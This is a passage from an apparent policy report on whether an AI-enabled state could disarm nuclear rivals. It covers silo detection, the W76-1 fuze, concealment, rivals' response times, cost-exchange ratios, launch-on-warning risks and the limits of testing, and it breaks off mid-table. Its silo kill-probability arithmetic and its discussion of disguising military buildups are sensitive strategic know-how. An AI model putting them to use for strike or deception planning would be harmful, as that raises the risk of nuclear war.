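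General John Hyten, who led the command from 2016 to 2019, said he had watched China's missile buildup through highly classified channels (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China's Expedited ICBM Program Has Been a Top US Secret*). The digging at Yumen began after he left, so he was probably describing the wider buildup. The Pentagon also reported each year from 2018 to 2020 that China appeared to be considering silos for its DF-41 missile. Intelligence about plans can therefore alert a rival before any digging starts.

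The Washington Times (2021) is better evidence of how fast the agencies spotted the digging itself. Its Pentagon sources said in August 2021 that the agencies had identified a third field within the past several weeks. If so, the agencies took roughly two or three months to spot the digging, and outside analysts found it only weeks later.

### How the fuze improves the odds against a silo

The W76-1 is a 100-kiloton warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles. Its fuze controls when it explodes. The warhead would destroy a silo if it exploded within a dome-shaped zone above and around the silo. For the hardest Russian silos, this zone extends about 100 metres along the ground. About half of Trident warheads land within 100 metres of their aim point, so with the old fuze, which worked at a fixed height, about half would destroy the silo.

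Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, explain how the new fuze improves on this:

1. The warhead measures its altitude while it is still 60 to 80 km up, before the air slows it much.
2. The fuze compares the result with the planned altitude. A warhead that is too high will probably overshoot, and one that is too low will probably fall short.
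3. The fuze adjusts the burst height, so that a warhead on course to overshoot explodes as it passes through the zone above the silo.
4. Planners aim about 100 metres beyond the silo. More of the misses are then overshoots, which the fuze can correct.

They estimate that this raises the chance of destroying the hardest silos to 86 percent. Three warheads with the old fuze would have about the same chance:

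1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88 percent.

Russia had 136 missiles in silos, and the United States had 506 of these warheads on its submarines. Suppose it fired two at each silo, every warhead arrived, and the misses were independent. The expected number of surviving silos would be

136 × 0.5² = 34 with the old fuze, and 136 × 0.14² ≈ 3 with the new one.

If one warhead in ten failed to arrive, about seven silos would survive instead of three. The fuze gives the United States this improvement without extra submarines, missiles or warheads. It does not help find submarines at sea or mobile launchers that have left their bases.

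### Who noticed the fuze

In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, said publicly that a modified fuze would let the warhead attack hardened targets. The fuze became a formal project in 1998, and the Navy received the first warhead that used it in February 2009. Before that delivery, the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze* had warned that the change would let British submarines, which carry the same missile, attack hardened targets for the first time.

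Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol brought the fuze to wider attention in March 2017, eight years after the first delivery and 20 years after Nanos's statement. By then, every warhead of this type at sea probably had it. In *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, Kristensen (2017) estimates that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets had risen from about 20 percent to 100 percent in a decade.

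Russian intelligence may have noticed the fuze before the public did, since it could read Nanos's remarks and American budget papers and may have had spies. Kristensen and colleagues do not say when Russia learned of the fuze. They doubt Russian officers would be surprised that their silos are vulnerable, since the officers would already expect American land-based missiles to destroy them. The case therefore shows that an important upgrade can escape public attention, but it does not show that the fuze caught Russia unprepared.

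The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds the warheads, says the new fuze adds no new military capability. Britain's defence ministry says the warhead's destructive power is unchanged. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) sets these denials against Pentagon budget papers that credit the fuze with "an efficient hard target kill capability".

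The British statement may be literally true, since the explosion is no larger. But the budget papers and Nanos's remarks are strong evidence that the warhead became better at destroying silos. The 86 percent figure is less certain, because this outside estimate depends on assumptions about the missile's accuracy and the strength of Russian silos. A spokesperson for the US agency declined to comment on the article.

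The upgrade was also slow. The Navy took about 11 years to get from a formal project to the first delivery, and expected to finish the last warheads in 2019. The Navy was in no hurry, and a state with AGI could probably do the design work much faster, but that state would still have to test and build more than a thousand fuzes.

### Which preparations a rival could see

A rival could watch a country build missile defences for years, but it would see far less of a search of existing data for launchers, which Winter-Levy described in the 80,000 Hours interview. The table lists the main parts of a disarming strike from most to least visible.

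| What the leader needs | What a rival could see | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | Factories, launches and orbits | How well they tell warheads from decoys |
| Radar satellites | Launches, orbits and radar signals | How well software recognises launchers |
| Ground-based interceptors | Silos, radars and flight tests | How many would work in a war |
| Underwater drones and seabed sensors | Shipyards, bases and cable-laying ships | Exact positions and detection ranges |
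| Better warhead fuzes | Budget papers and some test flights | The true chance of destroying a silo |
| Better analysis of images and sonar | Perhaps more computing and hiring | Nearly everything |
| Access to command networks | Nothing, unless the rival finds the intrusion | Nearly everything |

A rival that notices the visible parts early can save a lot of time. In the invented programme from the first section, AI cuts the fielding lag from 72 months to 47, and the leader starts building factories in month 8. If the rival notices 5 months later, as analysts did at Hami, and needs 36 months to respond, it is ready in month 49, which leaves the leader a window of only two months. If the rival takes 15 months to notice the factories, as at Yumen, the window lasts a year.

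The rival might not notice the hidden parts until the attack, so its ability to respond quickly would be of no use. This seriously weakens the argument from delay, because a leader that caught most launchers in garrison and most submarines in port might rely largely on existing missiles, better fuzes and better analysis.

Such a leader would have few defences against missiles that survived its strike, so the strike would have to be almost perfect. Thousands of interceptors would provide insurance, but they are the most visible system in the table. A rival that noticed them could send more submarines and launchers on patrol, which would also make the leader's hidden improvements less useful.

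### Hiding and disguising a buildup

In September 2026 General Guetlein told a conference that officials say little in public about Golden Dome's design because "we don't want to give the adversary a heads up", MeriTalk reported. He also said crews were already digging at sites across the country. Russia and China can therefore watch the construction, but they may not know how many interceptors to plan for.

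Pimpale suggests a bolder deception, in which a state puts nuclear weapons in orbit disguised as a data centre. A rival could track the satellites without knowing what they carried. But the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and many people would have to help build, load and launch them. One spy among them could expose the plan. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, told Moscow much about how the Navy followed Soviet submarines.

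A secret force also cannot intimidate anyone. Pimpale points out that a state that shows its superiority openly might make its rival give in without a war, whereas a covert plan works only if the state attacks.

A leader could use a less drastic disguise for its preparations by expanding a factory for internet satellites, then switching it to military ones. The rival would see the factory and the launches but might not recognise their purpose until flight tests began. This would disguise much of the slow work of building factories and training suppliers, though interceptors would still need some parts that internet satellites do not.

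### Restrictions on commercial images

The public learned of the silo field at Yumen from commercial satellite images, but governments can restrict such images. On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Planet told customers it would delay images of Iran, the Gulf states and nearby military bases by 14 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026). The delay later became an indefinite blackout, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). SatNews' *Pentagon Enforces Commercial Satellite Blackout Over Middle East War Zone* (2026) reports that the main American operators restricted images of the region after a formal White House request.

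A similar blackout over a construction site could delay public discovery for a long time. Lewis and Eveleth say they could not have found and identified the Yumen field without frequent, wide-area images like Planet's. But China and Russia have their own reconnaissance satellites, so a blackout would mainly affect journalists, outside researchers and states that have to buy their images.

Some buyers could also go elsewhere. Asia Times describes MizarVision, a Chinese company that owns no satellites but buys images from Western and other suppliers and uses AI to label military equipment in them. During the war it published the positions of American aircraft and THAAD batteries. Its work also shows how better analysis can reveal more without new satellites.

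Fake images are a newer problem. In July 2026 Google Earth released a tool for creating realistic fake satellite images, then temporarily withdrew it a day later after criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) argues that such images could mislead the public and outside analysts but would not fool another state's military intelligence.

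### What images leave uncertain

Analysts who see a silo in a satellite photo cannot tell whether it holds a missile, or even be certain that it is finished. In July 2021 a radar satellite detected outlines beneath one of the Yumen domes, but little else in the image was clear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*.

China had used fake silos before, and Lewis thought it might move a few missiles among many real silos. The United States once planned to do this with its MX missile, using 23 shelters per missile. At that ratio, the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami would hold only 10 missiles. If every silo held a DF-41 with three warheads, the total would be 690 warheads. Kristensen and Korda question Lewis's theory because one large field would have been enough for such a scheme.

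It is also hard to judge quality from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that American intelligence had found signs of corruption in China's missile forces, including silo lids that might not work properly.

A cautious military planner may assume the worst. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, said it did not matter why China was expanding its forces, only what those forces would be able to do. Kristensen and Korda call this view inadequate, because a state that ignores its rival's motives may respond in a way that provokes a further buildup. The silos may be partly a response to American missile defences and accurate warheads.

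The fuze could provoke a more dangerous reaction. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia might have only seven to ten minutes of warning before American submarine missiles destroyed Moscow. They fear that Russian leaders would let lower-ranking commanders order a launch. Russia could also rely more on launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before any warheads land. Either change would make a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

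## How fast rivals have answered: Chevaline, Russia's new weapons and China's buildup

Early notice helps a rival only if it can repair its deterrent in time. Britain, Russia and China have each changed their nuclear forces at least partly because of an opponent's missile defences. Britain took about 15 years, and Russia took 17 to field the first of its new weapons. China roughly tripled its warheads in about four years. A frightened state also has much faster options, but some of them make accidental war more likely.

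### Britain's Chevaline

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a defence around Moscow, which eventually had 64 nuclear-armed interceptors. Britain had four submarines, each with 16 Polaris missiles, and could count on having only one at sea. With three warheads per missile, that submarine carried

16 × 3 = 48 warheads,

fewer than the number of interceptors. The three warheads from each missile also landed close together, so one nuclear interceptor might destroy several.

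British scientists began studying ways to get through the defence in 1967, and the government chose a design in 1973. The new system, Chevaline, replaced one of each missile's three warheads with a carrier that released decoys. The decoys were meant to make the defence use up its interceptors on a cloud of similar-looking objects. Engineers also hardened the other two warheads against radiation from nearby nuclear explosions.

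Chevaline entered service in summer 1982, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of the British Parliament. That was 15 years after the studies began and about nine after the decision. Designing this new front end took longer than buying a finished missile, Polaris, and building submarines for it. Britain had its first Polaris submarine on patrol in 1968, five and a half years after agreeing to buy the missile from the United States.

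Chevaline cost about £1,000 million. In Hansard (1982), a peer asks whether the original estimate had been under £450 million. In 1984–85 prices, according to figures in Hansard (1985), Chevaline and new motors for the missiles cost about £2,000 million, while the original Polaris programme, which Chevaline was meant to keep effective, cost roughly £3,300 million, or about £825 million per submarine. Britain could have bought two more submarines for the same money, though it would also have had to pay to run them.

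Britain developed Chevaline mainly because of the Moscow defences, but they do not explain why it took so long. Much of the work was design and testing, which AI might shorten.

The government also kept the project secret until January 1980. A week after disclosing the total cost, the defence secretary refused to break it down by year because that would hint at the timetable (Hansard (1980)). So a country in the lead can't be sure its rival isn't responding just because it sees no response.

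### Russia's weapons after 2002

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer.

| Weapon | How it avoids missile defences | Status in 2026 | Years since June 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a glider launched by a rocket | Manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere, below interceptors that work only in space | 12 in service, the first since 2019 | 17 to first service |
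| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and can approach from any direction | In testing | 24 so far |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels underwater | In testing, with delivery planned for 2027 | 24 so far |

Putin has said that work on Avangard began in 2004, according to Kommersant's *Путин заявил о завершающей стадии работы над «Посейдоном» и «Буревестником»*. Soviet engineers had worked on a similar glider in the 1980s in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, so the full development took longer than Putin's date implies. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status*, an independent count, lists 12 Avangards in January 2026. Each carries one warhead, so together they make up less than 1 percent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, which *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates at roughly 1,800.

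Burevestnik failed nearly a dozen tests. One missile sank at sea, and seven people died trying to recover it. In October 2025 another flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. Russia has been building a probable launch site beside a warhead store since 2021, but by March 2026 it had finished only four of nine suspected launcher garages. Russia tested Poseidon again in October 2025. The Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, was due in 2021 but did not leave the building hall until November 2025.

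Russia has also been late with a more ordinary replacement, the Sarmat, a heavy missile for existing silos. Russia planned to introduce it in 2018, but it first flew successfully in April 2022. A failure in September 2024 badly damaged the test silo, and the next known success came in May 2026. Later satellite images suggest that Sarmat may now be in service, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis cited in Proto Thema's *Ο αρχικατάσκοπος του Πούτιν στέλνει πυρηνικές απειλές στη Δύση*.

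American defences were only part of the reason for these programmes. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia also wants parity with the United States, national prestige and a way to make up for its weaker conventional forces. They say Russian leaders see missile defence as a future risk. Russia has about 1,600 warheads on deployed land- and submarine-based missiles, and the United States has just over 40 interceptors that could stop them.

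Russia could therefore take its time, and a state in danger might work faster. But the repeated test failures suggest that more money and urgency would not have removed all the delay. The new weapons may also have competed with simpler ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the share of modern weapons in Russia's strategic forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, while Putin showed more interest in systems such as Poseidon and Burevestnik.

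### China's warheads

China has expanded much faster, partly because it has mostly added more weapons of kinds it already knew how to build.

| Year of estimate | Pentagon | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | – |
| 2022 | More than 400 | – |
| 2023 | More than 500 | – |
| 2024 | More than 600 | – |
| 2025 | Low 600s | About 600 |
| 2026 | – | About 620 |

The federation's latest figure comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), and its previous one from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos.

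The Pentagon says China's production has slowed but still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, close to the average of 100 a year in the Pentagon's figures for 2020 to 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon has not repeated its projection of 1,500 by 2035 since 2022.

Schneider argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026) that official estimates have usually been too low. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. Older forecasts, however, were too high. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it thought China might have over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's later figure.

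Plutonium may set the next limit. China had about 2.9 tonnes of it for weapons in 2023, perhaps enough for 1,000 warheads, or 2.9 kg each. Two new reactors could by some estimates produce another 330 kg a year. At the same ratio, that would supply

330 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 114 warheads a year.

China says the reactors are for civilian use. Other countries have struggled to run reactors of this type. China would also need plants to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, and the third of these will not be ready until the early 2030s.

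China has taken longer to arm its silos than to dig them. In 2025, five years after work began on the three desert fields, the Pentagon reported that more than 100 of the 320 silos probably held missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though the satellites could have missed it. In spring 2024 they saw that more than 30 silos at Yumen were covered, probably because crews were repairing faulty lids.

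American missile defences probably contributed to China's buildup, but they can't account for all of it. The interceptors in Alaska went on alert in 2004, 16 years before China began digging the new silos. The silo fields also lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that China worried about a non-nuclear attack on its forces too. The Pentagon believes China has a broader aim of offsetting American military power.

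### Responses ranked by speed

| Response | Approximate time | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Minutes, if the warning system and alert missiles already exist | A strike on silos and bases |
| Load bombers with nuclear weapons | Hours or days | A strike on weapons in storage |
| Send mobile launchers out of their garrisons | Hours | A strike on bases |
| Send more submarines to sea | Days to weeks | A strike on ports |
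| Netting and decoy launchers | Months | Searches by satellite |
| Extra warheads on submarine missiles | Months | Interceptors |
| More silos | About 20 months, longer to arm them | A strike on silos |
| Extra warheads on land-based missiles | Several years | Interceptors |
| Another submarine of an existing type | About 8 years in Russia | A strike on land forces |
| New missile decoys or delivery systems | 10 to 20 years | Interceptors |

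The times for loading warheads and building submarines are Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for Russia. Quieter Soviet submarines took about 17 years, so they belong in the last row.

None of these responses requires advanced AI, though AI would help a rival with the design work in the last row. It could also help the rival test decoys against the kind of software the leader might use to recognise them.

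Russia has recently shown how fast a state can disperse its forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers at two Russian air bases. Satellite images since then show most of the remaining Tu-95s at a base in the far east of the country and the Tu-160 bombers scattered among several airfields. But Russia dispersed them only after losing aircraft, and after a successful disarming strike it would be too late to disperse.

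Quick responses also leave gaps. A submarine at sea is safe from an attack on its port, but its missiles still have to get past any interceptors. Extra warheads give interceptors more targets, but they are useless if the missile carrying them is destroyed in its silo. If the attacker could strike by surprise but had few missile defences, a rival might restore its deterrent within weeks. Against a large, working missile defence, it would need more warheads and decoys, which could take years.

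Political leaders may hesitate as well. China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and it says it would raise its alert level if it came under nuclear threat. Kristensen and colleagues expect an attack to follow a period of tension, which would give crews time to install the warheads. They also think that corruption and the purge of senior officers may make President Xi Jinping less willing to release warheads in peacetime. If the country with the AGI lead attacked during a calm period, China might not have started any of its quick responses.

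### What the end of New START changed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, so Russia can now legally put more warheads on its existing missiles, which is one of its quicker responses. This speeds up Russia's response only slightly, because either country could have left the treaty with three months' notice.

Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase the number of warheads it deploys by up to 60 percent. Deploying the roughly 810 strategic warheads it now has in storage would add about 45 percent. So far Russia says it will stay within the old limits. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Fox News, in *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026), that a faster arms race would not suit Russia while its modernisation was going badly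 and the war in Ukraine was using its industrial capacity.

The loss of information may matter more. The treaty had allowed inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried, which satellites cannot see. Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges by 2023, but the treaty's end removed the framework for resuming them. A leader planning a disarming strike would know less about what the surviving missiles carried. Each side might also add warheads for fear that the other already had.

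Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months. When that period ended, the United States and Russia were not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

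### The cost-exchange ratio

Even a quick response fails if the leader can cancel it cheaply. The usual measure is

cost-exchange ratio = leader's cost of cancelling one more weapon ÷ rival's cost of adding it.

If the ratio is above 1, the rival can stay ahead while spending less. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, made it a test for the Strategic Defense Initiative that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them.

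Boost-phase interceptors in orbit fail this test. At the costs given earlier, the defender would spend $17 billion on satellites for each $20 million missile the attacker adds, a ratio of 850 to 1.

Decoys often have a similar effect on midcourse defences. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence fires four at each object, and a decoy costs $1 million. If the defence cannot recognise the decoy, the ratio is

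(4 × $10 million) ÷ $1 million = 40.

Software that recognised 90% of decoys would cut the ratio to 4, and recognising 99% would cut it to 0.4. Better recognition could therefore favour the leader even if interceptors got no cheaper.

The ratio has usually favoured the retaliating side because the leader must stop nearly every warhead, while the rival needs only a few to get through and can choose when and where to launch them. A Russian Borei submarine carries 16 missiles, each probably loaded with four warheads but with room for six. Filling the empty places would raise the submarine's load from 64 warheads to 96. At four interceptors per warhead, the leader would need 128 more interceptors.

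Silos can work in the same way against a disarming strike, because an attacker that can't tell empty silos from full ones has to target both. Firing two warheads at each of China's 320 new desert silos would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,700 warheads the United States has deployed.

Chevaline is a partial exception. It cost about £16 million for each of the 64 missiles on Britain's four submarines, because Britain had to spread the whole development cost over so few missiles. We can't calculate the cost ratio without knowing what the Moscow interceptors cost, but they clearly forced Britain to spend heavily. New countermeasures may therefore be much harder for a small nuclear state to afford than for the United States or Russia.

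A rival could also avoid missile defences altogether, however many interceptors the leader built. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that a rival might release underwater drones near ports or smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory.

### The price of a quick response

Launch on warning can protect missiles that would otherwise be destroyed, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal an American missile attack. In both cases people recognised the error in time.

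The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to believe them:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that one leads to a launch.

Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years, and each has a 1 percent chance of leading to a launch. The yearly risk of a launch is then 1 in 1,000. If a crisis makes false alarms five times as frequent and each one five times as likely to lead to a launch, the yearly risk rises to 1 in 40.

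Russia already keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes, and its 2024 nuclear policy allows their use when it receives reliable data on an incoming missile attack. But the space-based part of its warning system seemed to be down to three satellites, according to a March 2025 post on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. If the leader blinded some of the system's sensors, Russia would have to choose between firing on poor information and risking the loss of its missiles.

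China appears to be preparing for rapid launch too. It probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of moving his troops. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the battalion may have had a conventional role and that such exercises do not prove China has adopted launch on warning.

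Goldstein and Salib point out that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which makes the president an obvious target for assassination by AI-guided drones. Delegating that authority to more people would make retaliation harder to prevent, but it would also let more people start a war. If 30 officers could each launch alone, and each had the same small chance of doing so wrongly, the total risk would be about 30 times that from one officer.

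In Russia, only Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have the briefcases used to authorise a launch, and Putin's order is thought to need a countersignature from one of the other two. Russia also has a backup system, Sirena-M, which uses missiles to transmit launch codes. Such backups can help an order get through without giving local commanders the power to decide on a launch.

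States can avoid some of these dangers by preparing before they face an urgent threat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons during the transition to AGI. A nuclear state could protect its deterrent in the same way by routinely keeping more submarines at sea, building decoys and adding backup command links. These steps cost money even if the threat never arrives, but a state that has already taken them has less need to delegate launch authority or fire on an uncertain warning.

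## What tests could prove before a disarming strike

The leading country's doubts about a disarming strike may still protect a rival that responds too late. Such a strike allows only one attempt, and no country has ever tried one. Before ordering it, the leading country would want to know how many of the rival's weapons would survive, and peacetime tests can only partly answer that question.

### How many tests certainty would take

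As with locating 100 launchers, if each of 100 attacks succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p¹⁰⁰. The leader also has to find out what p is. To be 95 percent confident that it is at least a given value, the leader needs a run of n successes so long that a less reliable weapon would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing it:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p.

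| Reliability per target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors | Tests needed, without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 | 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 2,995 |
| 99.95% | 95% | 0.05 | 5,990 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 299 to 473. Short runs of success prove little. GMD's last four intercept tests all succeeded, but that shows with 95 percent confidence only that it works at least 47 percent of the time.

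A leader that could tolerate about ten surviving weapons would need far fewer tests of the strike itself, but it would then have to prove that its missile defences could stop them.

### How often long-range missiles fly

The United States tests its land-based Minuteman III missile "a few times a year" (Tingley, 2026, *US military test-launches nuclear-capable ICBM from California (photos)*). It launched three in 2025 and three in 2026, the latest on 17 November (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Air Force Test-Launches Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM*). The Navy launched four Trident submarine missiles in five days in September 2025 (Crew-Kelly, 2025, *Successful Trident II D5 Life Extension (D5LE) Launches Demonstrate Continued Readiness*).

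| Launch rate | Time for 299 tests | Time for 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, 3 a year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Trident, 4 a year | 75 years | 750 years |
| Falcon 9's pace, 150 a year | 2 years | 20 years |

Past test flights are evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Air Force has launched more than 300 Minuteman IIIs, about enough to show 99 percent reliability if none had failed. In November 2023, however, it destroyed one in flight after something went wrong (Associated Press, *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly*, 2023). The missile entered service in 1970, so its early flights reveal little about how well it works after decades of ageing. The Navy counts 197 successful Trident flights, but that total leaves out any failures.

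Old missiles are also too scarce for long test series. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that in 2020 the Secretary of Defense let the Air Force make fewer test flights a year to save parts. Running 299 tests would use up three-quarters as many Minutemen as the United States has on alert.

A state with AGI could build new missiles and launch them much more often. At Falcon 9's launch rate, it would need two years to show 99 percent reliability, but its rival could watch every launch.

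### Failures that happen together

All these figures assume that failures are independent. But weapons of one type share software, parts, maps and intelligence, so one mistake can affect them all.

Suppose the leader fires two warheads at each of 100 targets, and each warhead has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both warheads fail at about one target, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 37 percent. Suppose instead that half of the 10 percent comes from a software fault that would disable every warhead at once. The chance of destroying all 100 targets rises to about 72 percent, because failures are rarer when the fault is absent. But there is now a 5 percent chance that every target survives, and firing a third warhead at each target would not reduce that chance.

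More tests do not necessarily expose such a fault. If the decoys on the test range differ from the rival's real ones, 3,000 successful intercepts provide no more information about the real decoys than one would.

### Bunn and Tsipis on attacking silos

In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate missile guidance system. American planners feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos, and called this danger a "window of vulnerability", the phrase Winter-Levy now uses about AI. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examined how sure a Soviet planner could be of the result of such an attack.

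They started with the usual calculation. A Soviet warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of a silo, and half of the warheads would land within 250 metres of the point they were aimed at. That gave one warhead a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo. If a quarter of the missiles failed, two warheads had a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.63)² ≈ 72 percent.

Bunn and Tsipis then changed each assumption by an amount they considered modest.

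| Change | Share of silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Accuracy 10 percent worse | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| Explosions 25 percent less effective | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% |
| First explosions disrupt the second warheads | 65% |
| Unfavourable changes in all of these | 45% |
| The same, with every warhead's aim off by about 280 metres | 31% |

The last row adds what missile engineers call bias, the distance between the target and the average point where warheads land. If a map places one silo too far south, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos in the same way. Errors in the gravity model or the wind forecast can also push a whole group of warheads to one side. Even in an attack with 2,000 warheads, these errors do not average out as random ones do, because the warheads share them.

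Tests on a single range may not reveal a missile's bias on its wartime route. American missiles are tested from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest weather in the world. Weather and gravity vary from place to place, so a missile that is accurate on this route could be less accurate on the way to Russia. Distance can differ too. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 km, whereas many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000 km. The United States still uses the Kwajalein route. *US test-fires two unarmed Minuteman III ballistic missiles* (Stassis, 2024) reports two flights there of about 6,800 km.

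Engineers could not test some of the other assumptions. Nobody had ever exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion, so estimates of its strength came from theory and from scale models hit with chemical explosives. Nor had anyone sent a warhead through the dust cloud of an earlier blast. The warhead would be travelling at about six kilometres a second, and at that speed hitting a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. If the attacker waited for the dust to settle, the defender could launch its surviving missiles before the second wave arrived.

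Bunn and Tsipis concluded that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the silos, and that a planner could not count on destroying much more than half. They thought this protection might be temporary, because if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 percent of the missiles inside, even with some bad luck.

American submarine warheads have since become more accurate, but the common W76-1 is also much less powerful, so it has to explode closer to the silo. The W76-1's new fuze would correct part of an error along the flight path that all the warheads shared. It could not correct a sideways error, or one caused by wind after the fuze had measured the warhead's altitude. The earlier estimate, that about three of Russia's 136 silos would survive, assumed that each warhead's miss was independent of the others. If the warheads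 shared an error, many more silos could survive.

Later simulations can also seem more precise than they are. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes a simulated Russian attack on American silos in which 102 missiles survived, plus or minus nine. The simulation assumed that Russian explosions would not disrupt other Russian warheads. If that assumption is wrong, the number of surviving missiles could fall well outside that range.

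### Patriot in the Gulf War

Even a real battle can leave doubt about whether interceptors worked. In 1991 American crews fired 158 Patriot interceptors at Iraqi Scuds. These older Patriots exploded near their targets and sprayed them with fragments, unlike the PAC-3, which has to hit its target.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
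| After the war | Testimony to Congress | 96 percent |
| April 1992 | Army | About 70 percent success in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel |
| Later in 1992 | Army | At most 52 percent destroyed overall, with high confidence in 25 percent |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence for about 9 percent |

Bush's figure and the Army's April estimate come from The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). The last figure comes from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992).

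The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* explains why the early claims were wrong. The Patriot's computer recorded a probable kill when the interceptor exploded near where it expected the Scud to be. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. The Army also used "intercept" loosely. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), an interceptor that exploded within range of a Scud counted as a success even if the Scud's warhead survived.

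Iraq's Scuds were so badly built that many broke up as they fell, unintentionally creating effective decoys. At least 45 percent of the Patriots went after debris or false targets.

Checks on the ground were poor as well. The Army assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead if nobody reported damage, though some units had not looked for any. A single engineer inspected the sites in Saudi Arabia days or weeks after the impacts, and by then crews had often filled the craters and removed the debris.

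The 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of a kill, such as a Scud with Patriot fragments in it, so the true success rate could be higher. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, used television footage to argue that nearly all the Patriots had missed. Two other experts told the committee that a Scud could travel 35 metres between video frames, so a hit could look like a miss. They also thought the Scuds would have caused far more destruction if the Patriots had not worked. GAO concluded that the data were not enough to determine how well the Patriots had worked.

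The Army and Congress had dozens of engagements to study and more than a year to correct the first claims. In a disarming strike, a leader would not learn that its estimate was wrong until the surviving missiles launched.

### What a leader can rehearse

| Part of the attack | Possible in peacetime | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Missile accuracy | Flights over a test range | Wartime routes and weather, and the effects of nearby explosions |
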